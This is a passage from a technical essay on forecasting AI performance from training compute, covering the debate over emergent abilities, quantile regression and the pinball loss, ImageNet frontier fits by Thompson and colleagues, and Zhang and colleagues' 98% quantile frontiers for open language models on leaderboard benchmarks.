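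Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that some jumps remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models with the same data sources, tokenizer and architecture. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, all the models scored about 25%, no better than guessing, until their training loss fell to about 2.2, when accuracy began to climb. The same happened on a Chinese exam benchmark and on school mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

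On the two exam benchmarks, the researchers also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure. It began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score, a squared-error measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, was already improving before that point, so it is less clear evidence for a threshold. Du and colleagues argue that such an improvement doesn't always mean that a model is better at the task. If they are right about the threshold, results from models with a loss above 2.2 give almost no information about later MMLU scores, and changing the metric or the curve won't improve the forecast.

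The two sides are partly talking about different things, because the change that Du and colleagues found is a bend from flat to rising rather than an instant leap, and a smooth S-curve has such a bend too. A forecaster needs to know whether any measurable signal comes before the bend. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because they were too noisy, and found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain level of compute, which differed between tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

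Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation, in which chance plays a large part. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The researchers then tested the models on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. The share of successes rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump when one happened to succeed.

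The clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues partly reset a 500-million-parameter language model and retrained it from 80 different starting points on a mix of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, some copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. A model three times as large consistently scored around 25% or above. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring threshold alone can't explain it. The split also limits how useful a curve through the average is for forecasting, because when half of the runs fail and half succeed, almost no individual model gets the average score.

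## What does a low-quantile regression show that the average does not?

A forecaster can estimate what the best models can do, rather than the average model, by fitting a line that only a small share of models beat. Thompson and colleagues did this for ImageNet, with a line that about 10% of models beat. In the 2022 data, this line is almost parallel to the average line. Reaching an error of 5% takes about a sixth as much compute on this line as on the average line, and reaching 1% takes about a ninth as much. Both differences are small compared with the gaps between functional forms.

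### Unequal penalties

A quantile is the value below which a chosen share, τ, of the numbers fall. When τ is 50%, it is the median. Sorting a list of scores is enough to find its quantiles, but not when the scores come from models that all used different amounts of compute. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) treats a quantile as the solution to a minimisation problem, which also works for fitting a line.

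Least squares penalises the square of each gap. Quantile regression uses the pinball loss instead, which penalises gaps on the two sides of the line at different rates. If u is an observed value minus the fitted value, then

loss = τ × u when u is positive

loss = (1 − τ) × |u| when u is negative

With τ = 0.1, a model adds 0.1 to the loss for each unit it lies above the line and 0.9 for each unit it lies below. The line that minimizes the total loss is therefore low, with few models beneath it.

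Suppose that five models used the same compute and have errors of 10%, 12%, 16%, 22% and 40%. The table shows the total loss for each possible answer:

| Candidate value | Loss at τ = 0.1 | Loss at τ = 0.25 | Loss at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 12% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 22 |
| 16% | 12.0 | 15.0 | 20 |
| 22% | 27.0 | 25.5 | 23 |
| 40% | 90.0 | 75.0 | 50 |

For the candidate 12% at τ = 0.25, three models lie above it, by 4, 10 and 28 points, and add 0.25 × 42 = 10.5 to the loss. One lies below it by 2 points and adds 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The total of 12.0 is the lowest in its column, so 12% is the 25% quantile. By the same method, the 10% quantile is 10% and the median is 16%. The mean is 20%.

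Moving the candidate up slightly reduces the penalty by τ per unit for each model above it and increases the penalty by 1 − τ per unit for each model below it. The total penalty is smallest when these changes balance, which happens when the share of models below the candidate is τ.

A regression fits a line, a + bx, by finding the a and b that give the smallest total loss. At τ = 0.5 this minimises the sum of the absolute gaps between the data points and the line, an idea that dates from the eighteenth century. In *Quantile regression 40 years on*, Koenker (2017) recalls that he and Bassett began to explore other quantiles in the mid-1970s, and says he knows of nobody who had seen a use for them in regression before that.

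The 10% line is fitted to all the models, not just the best 10%, and each model counts as good or bad relative to others with similar compute. So a small model with an error of 20% can lie below the line while a huge one with an error of 12% lies above it.

Quantiles are also less sensitive to outliers than means. If the worst of the five models had an error of 80% instead of 40%, the mean would rise from 20% to 28%, but none of the three quantiles would change. Likewise, if the record-holding ImageNet model is already below the 10% line, halving its error would not move the line. The 10% line therefore shows what good teams achieve fairly regularly, and the record can be well below it.

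### Quantiles and logarithms

The 10% quantile of error corresponds to the 90% quantile of accuracy, because ranking models by accuracy reverses their ranking by error. The five models have accuracies of 90%, 88%, 84%, 78% and 60%, and the model with the lowest error is the one with 90% accuracy. The ranking also reverses when performance is measured as 1/error.

More generally, a quantile keeps its place under any transformation that preserves the order of the values. Koenker writes the rule as

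Q of h(Y) = h(Q of Y)

where Q is the τ quantile and h is an increasing function such as the logarithm. If h is decreasing, as with 1/error, τ becomes 1 − τ.

The mean depends on the scale used for averaging. Averaging the five errors directly gives 20%, averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 17.6%, and averaging 1/error and converting back gives 15.8%. The median is 16% in all three cases.

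Least-squares fits of the semi-log, power-law and reciprocal-log forms therefore estimate different averages of the error, while quantile fits of the same forms all estimate the same frontier and differ only in the shape of the curve. On ImageNet the averages are close together because the models scatter little around the line. With the scatter in the 2022 data, the ordinary mean of the error is only about 0.7% higher than the geometric mean, or 17.5% instead of 17.4%.

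A forecaster could use this property to choose a curve for the frontier. Koenker suggests dividing all the values by their geometric mean and then finding the Box–Cox parameter λ that gives the smallest pinball loss. He knows of no study that has used this method. Thompson and colleagues fitted only the power law to the 10% quantile, so we can't tell from their work whether the best ImageNet models follow a different curve from the average ones.

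### When the frontier has its own slope

The frontier and the average can improve at different rates if the spread of results changes with compute. Let x be log compute, and suppose that

log e = a + b × x + (s₀ + s₁ × x) × u

where u is random scatter that averages zero and doesn't depend on compute. The term in brackets, which has to be positive, sets the size of the scatter. The average line is a + bx. If Q is the τ quantile of u, the quantile line is

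(a + s₀ × Q) + (b + s₁ × Q) × x

so its slope is b + s₁ × Q. At low quantiles Q is negative, and for normally distributed scatter it is −1.28 at the 10% quantile. The two lines are parallel only if s₁ is zero, which means that the spread is the same at every level of compute.

In this invented example, the average line has a slope of −0.10, or a scaling exponent of 10, and u is normal:

| Spread as compute grows | s₁ | Slope of the 10% line | Exponent of the 10% line | Compute factor to halve the error |
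|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows | −0.01 | −0.087 | 11.5 | 2,800 |
| Stays constant | 0 | −0.100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Widens | +0.01 | −0.113 | 8.9 | 470 |

A forecaster who assumes that the frontier moves as fast as the average will be too optimistic about the frontier if the spread narrows, because the average model is then catching up with the best ones. If the spread widens, the same assumption is too pessimistic.

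A low-quantile regression can show a relationship even when the average does not change. Noh, El Ghouch and Van Keilegom (2011), in *On Assessing Model Adequacy in Linear Quantile Regression*, simulated data in which the explanatory variable changes only the spread of the outcome. The mean stays at zero, so least squares finds no relationship, but every quantile except the median changes. If compute worked like this, more of it would produce both better and worse models, and only a quantile regression would detect that the best were improving.

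Whether the lines are parallel also depends on the scale. Koenker's *Quantile Regression in R* shows this with data on the food spending of 235 Belgian working-class households in the nineteenth century. With each extra unit of income, food spending rises by 0.34 units at the 5% quantile, 0.56 at the median and 0.71 at the 95% quantile, so the lines spread apart as income rises. When Koenker plots both variables on logarithmic axes, the spread looks much more even.

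Thompson and colleagues fitted their ImageNet lines to log error. Parallel lines on that scale mean the best models' error is a constant percentage below the average, so their lead in percentage points shrinks as error falls.

### The ImageNet frontier in 2020 and 2022

The two versions of the study disagree about whether the frontier is harder to move than the average:

| Version | Models | Fit | Exponent α | 95% interval | Compute factor to halve the error |
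|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51 | Mean | 9 | 7–13.9 | 500 |
| 2020 | 51 | 10% quantile | 11 | Not given | 2,000 |
| 2022 | 80 | Mean | 12.1 | 10.6–14.1 | 4,400 |
| 2022 | 80 | 10% quantile | 11.9 | 10.6–13.5 | 3,800 |

In 2020, the best models had lower error than the average at the same compute, but each further halving of their error took a compute increase about four times as large as on the average line. Thompson and colleagues described this as "an even greater dependence" of performance on computation. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10^α times the compute, which is 10^9 on the average line and 10^11 on the frontier.

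However, the evidence for that difference is weak. The frontier's exponent of 11 is well inside the mean fit's interval of 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to between 130 and 15,000 times the compute per halving. The two slopes differ by about 0.02, which is no bigger than the standard error of the mean fit's slope alone.

The 2020 lines also can't both continue for long. Because the average line is steeper, it eventually meets the frontier line, and beyond that point the average model would beat the top 10%. The paper gives no equation for the frontier line, but if the scatter is normal, the frontier is about 0.13 below the average in log error in the middle of the data. The lines would then meet at roughly six powers of ten more compute than that midpoint, at an error of about 5%. Because the published exponents are rounded, the error where they meet could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

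In the 2022 data the difference is close to zero and has the opposite sign. The slope is −0.082 for the mean (standard error 0.006) and −0.084 for the 10% quantile (standard error 0.005). Thompson and colleagues concluded that scaling is similar for all models and for only the cutting-edge ones. The frontier exponent is 11.9, and the mean exponent is 12.1 in their table but rounded to 12.5 in their main text. Using the rounded figure makes the difference look three times as large, 0.6 instead of 0.2.

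The mean exponent more likely rose from 9 to about 12 because the revision included additional models than because it measured compute differently. When Thompson and colleagues went back to counting operations per pass for one comparison in the revision, the exponent for the field as a whole was still 12.2.

That comparison also gives a rough check on the frontier's slope. EfficientNet, a family of image models of different sizes, is at or near the frontier at most levels of compute, and its exponent of 12.3 is close to the field's. NASNet, another family, has an exponent of only 5.3, which would mean that halving the error takes about 40 times as much compute, rather than thousands of times as much. But extending NASNet's trend to the compute of one of the largest vision models gives an error of 6.85%, more than two points lower than any real model's. Thompson and colleagues infer that NASNet's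 line is steep because its smaller models are poor, not because larger ones would be good. A family's slope is therefore a guide to the frontier's only if the whole family stays close to the frontier.

These are the error rates on the two 2022 lines, with compute as network operations relative to AlexNet:

| Compute relative to AlexNet | Mean fit | 10% quantile fit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 21.1% | 2.4 points |
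| 100 | 16.1% | 14.3% | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 11.0% | 9.7% | 1.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6% | 6.6% | 1.0 points |

The shrinking gap is also relevant to the power law's lead over the semi-log form, which seemed to come mostly from its assumption that models deviate from the curve by a constant percentage of their error. The quantile lines are nearly parallel on a logarithmic scale, as they should be under that assumption, at least for the better half of the models. This supports the power-law regression's treatment of scatter but adds little evidence about the shape of its curve.

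### What each line forecasts

The equations of the 2022 lines are

mean: log e = −0.629 − 0.082 × log C

10% quantile: log e = −0.676 − 0.084 × log C

For a target error of 5%, log e is −1.301. The mean line then gives

log C = (1.301 − 0.629)/0.082 = 8.2

and the quantile line gives

log C = (1.301 − 0.676)/0.084 = 7.4

The table compares these results with the semi-log fit to the same 80 models. All figures are multiples of AlexNet's network operations:

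| Target error | Power law, mean | Power law, 10% quantile | Semi-log, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33,000 | 7,200 | 9,300 |
| 5% | 1.6 × 10^8 | 2.8 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^5 |
| 1% | 5 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^6 |

At 10% error, the choice of regression and the choice of curve matter about equally. Moving from the mean to the 10% quantile divides the compute needed by 4.6, and moving from the power law to the semi-log form divides it by 3.6. At 5% error, the factor is about 6 for the quantile and about 500 for the curve. At 1%, it is 9 for the quantile and 10 billion for the curve. The published projections, which compare the power law with the reciprocal-log form, differ by even more.

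If compute for image models grew fivefold a year, as it has for frontier language models, a sixfold increase would take 13 months and a ninefold increase would take 16 months. The choice between the power law and the semi-log form would shift the date for 5% error by almost four years and the date for 1% error by about fourteen years.

The quantile matters so much less because it mainly moves the line up or down. If two parallel lines are a distance g apart in log error and have slope −b, the ratio between their compute requirements is

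10^(g/b)

at every target. In the middle of the 2022 data, g is about 0.05, which gives a ratio of 4. The increase to 6 and then 9 comes entirely from the difference of 0.002 between the slopes, which is well within the margin of error. Rounding alone would allow any ratio from about 4.5 to 7 at 5% error and from 6 to 14 at 1%. Different functional forms, by contrast, keep moving apart as the target gets harder.

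Uncertainty about the quantile line's slope also affects the forecast more than the choice between the mean and quantile lines. If the quantile line pivots around the middle of the data, varying its exponent from 10.6 to 13.5 changes the compute needed for 5% error by a factor of 27, and for 1% error by a factor of nearly 3,000.

Thompson and colleagues projected dollar costs and carbon emissions from mean fits to hardware burden, and published no quantile fit for that measure. If the same ratios applied, using the frontier would lower each ImageNet figure in their power-law column by at most about a factor of ten. The estimated cost of reaching 5% error would fall from $10^9 to roughly $200 million. The cost of reaching 1% error would still be about $10^15.

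The 10% quantile is also only one possible definition of the frontier, and how well it suits a forecast depends on how many teams will train models at the level of compute being forecast. If ten teams train independent models at that level, the chance that at least one beats the 10% line is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. With two teams, it is 19%. Very large training runs are rare, so the best result at the highest level of compute may be closer to the average line than the best result among many models trained with less compute.

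### Why the pseudo-R² looks low

In the 2022 regression table, the mean fit has an R² of 0.712 and the quantile fit has a "pseudo-R²" of 0.557. The two numbers measure different things, so the lower one does not show that compute explains the best models less well than the average ones.

Koenker and Machado (1999) proposed the second measure in *Goodness of Fit and Related Inference Processes for Quantile Regression*. It has the same structure as R² but uses the pinball loss:

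pseudo-R² = 1 − (total loss around the fitted line)/(total loss around a constant)

The constant is the τ quantile of all the values, ignoring compute. In the five-model example, it would be 10% for τ = 0.1. A pseudo-R² of 0.557 means using compute reduces the total pinball loss by 55.7%.

Because R² uses squared gaps and the pseudo-R² doesn't, the same improvement gives different numbers. Suppose that a fitted line halves the typical gap. The squared gaps fall to a quarter, so R² is 0.75, but the pinball loss falls only to a half, so the pseudo-R² is 0.5. If log errors are normally distributed, both overall and around a line with constant scatter, the relationship is exact at every quantile:

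pseudo-R² = 1 − √(1 − R²)

An R² of 0.712 then corresponds to a pseudo-R² of 0.46. The published pseudo-R² of 0.557 would correspond to an R² of about 0.80. The fit with the lower published value may therefore be the closer one, although the 80 models may not follow a normal distribution.

The documentation for *goodfit*, a function in the statistics language R, says the two measures are not comparable. It also says the quantile measure is always smaller, which is too strong. In Noh and colleagues' simulated data where only the spread changes, R² is zero but the quantile measure is positive at every quantile except the median.

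Koenker (2013) wrote on the R mailing list that "R-squared is evil" and that his software therefore doesn't calculate an equivalent for quantile regression automatically. He did give a formula for comparing two models at the same τ when one is a special case of the other. It can't be used to compare a mean fit with a quantile fit, or the 10% quantile with the 50% quantile.

### Very few models lie below the line

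By design, only about a tenth of the models are below a 10% quantile line, or about 5 of 51 in 2020 and 8 of 80 in 2022. Koenker's more exact rule is that the quantile τ (here 0.1) must be between N/n and (N + p)/n, where n is the number of models, p the number of fitted coefficients and N the number of models strictly below the line. A straight line has two coefficients, so N is 4 or 5 in the 2020 data and between 6 and 8 in the 2022 data.

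The fitted line also normally passes exactly through two of the models, because it has two coefficients. The other models affect the line only through which side of it they fall on and how much compute they used. The 2020 frontier's exponent of 11 is therefore the slope between two ImageNet models. A few more papers with usable compute figures could have shifted the line to a different pair.

Fits this far from the centre of the data are usually less precise than an average. With normal, constant scatter, the standard error of a quantile line is larger than that of the mean line by a factor of

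√(τ × (1 − τ)) / φ

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that quantile. This is 1.25 for the median, 1.7 for the 10% quantile and 3.7 for the 1% quantile. A forecaster would need about three times as many models to estimate the 10% line as precisely as the mean, and about fourteen times as many for the 1% line.

The published standard errors don't follow this pattern. The frontier's slope has a standard error of 0.005, slightly smaller than the mean slope's 0.006. If the scatter were normally distributed, it would be about 0.010. At 0.010, the 95% interval for the frontier's exponent would run from about 9.6 to 15.6, or 800 to 50,000 times the compute per halving.

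The smaller standard error could be correct if good models cluster near the frontier while poor ones are spread far above it. The frontier line's position fits that explanation, since it is only about 0.05 below the mean in log error, and normally distributed scatter would put it about 0.065 below. With so few models in the tail, though, the usual formulas for the standard error are unreliable. Someone with the original data could check by bootstrapping, an option in Koenker's software. They would draw many random samples from the 80 models, with repeats allowed, refit both lines to each sample, and count how often the frontier is steeper than the average.

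Mistakes in the compute figures can also make a model look unusually efficient, if they understate its compute. In the middle of the 2022 data, understating a model's compute by a factor of four is enough to move it from the average line to the frontier. Thompson and colleagues note that papers sometimes confuse single operations with multiply-adds, which contain two operations each, and that mistake alone can cause a twofold error. Luck on the test matters much less. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so at these error rates a model's score varies randomly by about 0.2 percentage points, while the lines are almost 2 points apart.

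Teams rarely write papers about models that perform badly for their size, so the average published model is probably closer to the frontier than the average trained model. The best models at a given level of compute tend to be recent, so better methods may explain some of the gap between the lines.

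## What do frontier fits show for language models?

Only about eight ImageNet models lay below Thompson and colleagues' 10% line. For language models, forecasters have thousands of data points, because anyone can download an open model and modify it. Zhang and colleagues combined about 5,000 existing sets of benchmark results with about 2,000 new ones, and estimated the best scores that developers reliably reach at each level of compute. This frontier was fairly stable over time on four of six benchmarks. On mathematics, it rose so quickly that training compute alone poorly predicts the best attainable score.

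### Many variants of a few base models

Most existing results come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the same tests on every entry until March 2025. Most entries are modified versions of a base model such as Meta's Llama 3 8B. The base model's developer pays for pretraining, the long and expensive phase in which the model learns to predict text. Other people then post-train it, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems, usually for a small fraction of that cost.

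Each data point pairs a post-trained model's score with the pretraining compute of its base model. All the variants of one base therefore stand in a column above the same compute value, and post-training can only change their height. The frontier is the 98% quantile of the score, so about one model in fifty should beat it. These are the estimates at 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute:

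| Benchmark | What it tests | Frontier score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 0.828 |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 0.700 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.563 |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 0.539 |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about long texts | 0.535 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.424 |

In a summary for non-specialists, Zhang and colleagues call this the "best performance reliably achievable" for a given budget. The word "reliably" needs qualifying, because a randomly chosen model reaches the 98% quantile only 2% of the time. If a developer's attempts were independent draws from the same population, it would need about 34 of them for an even chance of reaching that quantile at least once, and about 114 for a 90% chance. Post-training is cheap enough to make that many attempts realistic, but they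 would not have been realistic on ImageNet, where each attempt meant training a new model.

### Choosing the curve

Zhang and colleagues fitted the quantile with a smoothed version of the pinball loss. If u is a model's score minus the frontier, on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is

(1/κ) × ln(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1) × u

with τ = 0.98 and κ = 50. Far from the line this matches the ordinary pinball loss, and near the line it replaces the sharp corner with a curve, which makes the minimum easier to find.

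The smoothing also raises the frontier. A model two points below the line counts as about a quarter of a model above the line, so the line rises until these partial counts add up to 2%. If scores at a given compute were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the line would be about 2.5 points too high, near the 99.5% quantile.

Zhang and colleagues compared four shapes. The constant ignores compute altogether. The binned version splits the compute axis into intervals and gives each its own constant. The sigmoid has a floor and a ceiling that the fit chooses. The I-spline is a more flexible curve, built from smooth pieces that can only rise. They divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others each lasting a quarter, then fitted each shape to one period and tested it on the next:

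| Shape | Pinball loss × 1,000, same period | Pinball loss × 1,000, next period | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Binned | 4.01 | 5.00 | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| I-spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

Calibration error is the gap between the share of models at or below the line and the intended 98%. On the next period's models, the sigmoid had the smallest calibration error and practically the same pinball loss as the I-spline. The sigmoid is also simpler, so it was a reasonable choice.

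Using compute cut the next-period pinball loss by only about a fifth. Much of the remaining loss comes from ordinary models that score well below the frontier, and a better frontier curve can't remove it. At τ = 0.98, a model 20 points below the line has a loss of 0.004, about the same as the sigmoid's average loss in the period used for fitting.

For a forecaster, the main limit of the test is that Zhang and colleagues, to avoid extrapolating, scored each curve only at levels of compute that occurred in both periods. They also didn't try a power law or either of Thompson and colleagues' exponential forms. Their result supports the sigmoid as a description of the frontier within the data, but it doesn't show that it would give the best forecast for a model with 100 times more compute.

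### What "within 2%" means

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the sigmoid from one period carried over well to the next. Zhang and colleagues put typical coverage errors, in and out of sample, at 1% to 2%. This is easy to misread as a statement about scores. Coverage error is

(share of models at or below the line) − 0.98

so an error of −2 points means that 4% of the newer models beat the old frontier instead of 2%. It doesn't tell us by how much they beat it.

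Coverage can also reveal a frontier that has become too low, but it can barely detect one that is too high. If no model beats the line, coverage is 100% and the error is +2 points, the largest positive error possible. A flat line at a score of 100% would therefore also stay "within 2%" in every period. Small intervals of compute add noise as well. With 30 models in an interval, even a perfect frontier would have an average absolute error of about 2.2 points by chance.

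The pinball loss does penalise a line that is too high, but only by 0.002 for every 10 points. This loss was also stable on the four benchmarks, which is better evidence that their frontiers barely moved. Results from newly tested models also suggest this. Zhang and colleagues ran about 2,400 open models that had never been on the leaderboard, including later families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and the old frontier still lay above nearly all the best scores outside mathematics. But a line drawn too high would pass this test too.

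Stability may also depend on the choice of benchmarks. An earlier version of the leaderboard used six different ones. Scores on several of them jumped between the first two periods, and by the third period all six had stopped improving. MMLU was the only one where the frontier was still clearly related to compute. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other five were too old, or that their questions had leaked into training data.

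### The mathematics frontier

On MATH Lvl 5, newer models scored above the old frontier more often than intended. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, mostly in the first comparison. Among the newest models, the MATH Lvl 5 frontier rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general improvement among models trained with less.

The most striking figures come from a separate fit, which uses a model's number of parameters and its release date in place of compute:

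| Benchmark | 98% quantile for a 13-billion-parameter model, earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Lvl 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The rise from 0.03 to 0.94 is therefore not a change at fixed compute. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and one trained on 18 trillion takes nine times as much. Later models of a given size have often been trained on more text. The extra text may explain much of the MMLU-Pro rise, since that benchmark's frontier was stable when Zhang and colleagues measured it against compute. It can't easily explain all of the rise in mathematics, where the frontier shifted even when measured against compute.

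Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. At that compute, the leaderboard curve based on compute puts the mathematics frontier at 0.539. The size-and-date fit, which includes newer models, puts it at 0.94 for a recent model of that size. The two differ by 2.6 in natural log odds. If ten times the compute added 1 to the log odds (an invented slope), a forecaster using the first curve would expect to need 400 times as much compute to reach 0.94. If that curve's fitted ceiling were below 0.94, the forecaster would conclude that no amount of compute would be enough.

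A compute-only curve for mathematics therefore needs a date, and a forecast needs an assumption about how far the curve will move. The size of past moves isn't enough to choose that assumption, because a score of 0.94 leaves little room for another rise on the same benchmark.

Leaked questions could account for some of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, by checking whether models released after the contest scored higher on it than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. In a sample of 90, the later models did slightly better than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The comparison takes the MATH-500 scores as given, so it can't rule out leakage on older mathematics problems like those in MATH Lvl 5.

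### Base models and the best of their descendants

Zhang and colleagues also found that official base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, whereas the upper frontier of post-trained models rose much more steadily with compute. They conclude that extra pretraining shows up more reliably in the scores models can reach after post-training than in the base model's own score.

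How far base models fell below the frontier depended on the task. They were fairly close to it on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, probably because knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while a base model may need further training to lay out a solution or obey a formatting rule. On MUSR, larger post-trained models had a clear advantage over smaller ones but larger base models did not, so a forecaster looking only at base models might have concluded that size was irrelevant.

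Part of the contrast is statistical. Each base model is a single result, affected by the quirks of its data and design, whereas the frontier summarises many results and so zigzags less. The fit also constrains the sigmoid never to fall. A fairer comparison would set the frontier against an average of many base models at each level of compute, but there are too few base models for that.

### Why not use the best score?

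The simplest frontier would be the highest score at each level of compute. Zhang and colleagues rejected it mainly because the highest score depends on how many models people happened to train. In this invented example, every variant of a base model is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5:

| Number of variants | Expected best score | True 98% quantile | Expected number above the quantile |
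|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.7 | 50.3 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 52.5 | 50.3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 56.2 | 50.3 | 20 |

The best score rises by 8.5 points even though the variants are no better. A curve through the best scores will be too steep if popular base models tend to be larger, and too flat if hobbyists prefer small models.

The other problem is isolated outliers. One variant of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 0.83 on BBH and 0.48 on MATH Lvl 5, while the next-best variants of the same base model scored 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, and that an isolated spike may come from tuning to the benchmark or from leaked answers. The model's name begins with "Benchmaxx", which also suggests tuning to the benchmark.

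A 98% quantile alone offers little protection against such a model when there are fewer than 50 variants. Two percent of them is less than one model, so the quantile is the best score in the sample. Llama 3.2 1B had 22 and 25 variants in the two periods with figures for it, so a quantile fitted only to those variants would have passed through the outlier. The many other models with similar compute and the sigmoid's smooth shape keep the fitted curve lower.

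### Which models are in the sample?

The quantile has a weakness too, because it depends on the mix of published models. Suppose the base model above has 1,000 variants. If developers published only the best half, the 98% quantile of the published variants would be the 99% quantile of the full set, and the frontier would rise from 50.3 to 51.6. If developers instead published the full set and hobbyists added 1,000 weak variants, the frontier would fall to 48.8. The best score would be the same in all three cases. A quantile is robust to the number of attempts only if the added attempts match the quality of the old ones.

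The mix of base models on the leaderboard is very uneven. In the first period, base models with at least ten variants account for 436 models, and 299 of those are variants of Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. Every other base in that period has fewer than 50 variants. Llama 3 8B has 633 variants across all four periods, while Llama 2 70B has 14 in the first and 10 in the last. Because the fit sums the loss over models, the bases with the most variants influence the curve most, and at compute levels with fewer models the frontier is largely an interpolation.

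Hundreds of variants of one base model also provide less information than the same number of independently trained models would, because they share the same pretraining and many use similar data and methods for post-training. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this redundancy. Their procedure for choosing which models to test spreads the choice across the compute range and favours models that most reduce the curve's uncertainty relative to how much of the testing budget they use. It nearly reproduced the full frontier with about 20% of the full testing budget, and 5% was enough on GPQA and MUSR.

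They acknowledge that the frontier depends on the models they could observe and that selection could move it, but they don't estimate by how much. One way to do so would be to give each base model equal weight, refit the curve, and see whether the frontier at 10^24 FLOP changes.

The choice of 98% for τ, which defines the frontier, is also untested. An appendix on sensitivity varies two mostly technical settings, κ (from 20 to 1,000) and the strength of a penalty that keeps the fitted slope from becoming extreme. The results held up except under the strongest penalty. With the spread of 5 points in the example, moving τ from 90% to 98% raises the line by 3.9 points, and moving it to 99% adds another 1.4. Under normal scatter, locating a 98% line takes about eight times as many models as locating the mean with the same accuracy.

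### Other ways to draw a frontier

Forecasters who want to predict dates often use a running maximum, which keeps only the models that set a record when they came out. Ho and colleagues applied this to their capability index and found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They fitted the frontier against time, so it doesn't show how much compute a given score requires. A running maximum can't fall, and like the best score, it is sensitive to the number of attempts. It also discards every model that used more compute than the record holder and did worse, though a developer planning an expensive run would want to know about such failures.

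*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores, three from release date and three from log compute. Two predict the score directly with a sigmoid. The other four use a straight line fitted to frontier models to predict a general measure of capability, then convert that measure into a benchmark score. The measure is either an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, or the main component shared by many benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' data give some support to using a common component. Three components accounted for about 95% of the variance across their six benchmarks, and only the first clearly rose with compute.

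Economists have a different tool for the same problem, designed to measure how far firms fall short of best practice. In stochastic frontier analysis, which *Mixed Frequency Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026) dates to around 1977, a model's score would be

score = f(log C) + v − u

where f is the frontier, v is ordinary noise that can be positive or negative, and u is inefficiency, which can't be negative. A lucky result can lie above the frontier without moving it much, because the method attributes the excess to v. A quantile fit makes no such distinction between luck and skill.

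Nobody observes v and u separately, so the method separates them by the shape of the scatter. It assumes that noise is symmetrical and attributes a longer tail of poor results to inefficiency. *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) stresses that every version relies on assumptions about these two hidden terms. Benchmark scores could easily violate these assumptions. A few models tuned to the test would create a long tail of good results, and the method might then find little or no inefficiency. As with quantile lines, the frontier's slope can differ from the average line's only if the spread changes with compute, so the analyst has to let u vary with compute, which requires another assumption.

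Data envelopment analysis omits the noise term, as *Economic resources, sporting efficiency and uncertainty* (2026) notes in comparing the two methods. It fits a frontier of straight segments over the best observed cases. *CP-Agent* (2026) applied it to programming agents built on language models, with the average cost per problem as the input and the share of problems solved on the first try as the output. Three methods were rated fully efficient, all built on DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, and one of them was the plain model. In the version of the analysis used there, the cheapest option is always on the frontier, however badly it performs, because no combination of the others costs less. Applied to the leaderboard, the analysis would also treat the anomalous Llama variant's result as genuine.

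A mean regression can be used to examine the frontier too, as Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did with 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. They regressed the log odds of a right answer on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, on log compute, the period of release and the developer. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log odds on average. They then looked at the top scorer in the first and last periods. The predictions here follow from their coefficients:

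| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 10^23.9 | 15% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10^27.6 | 90% | 84.6% |

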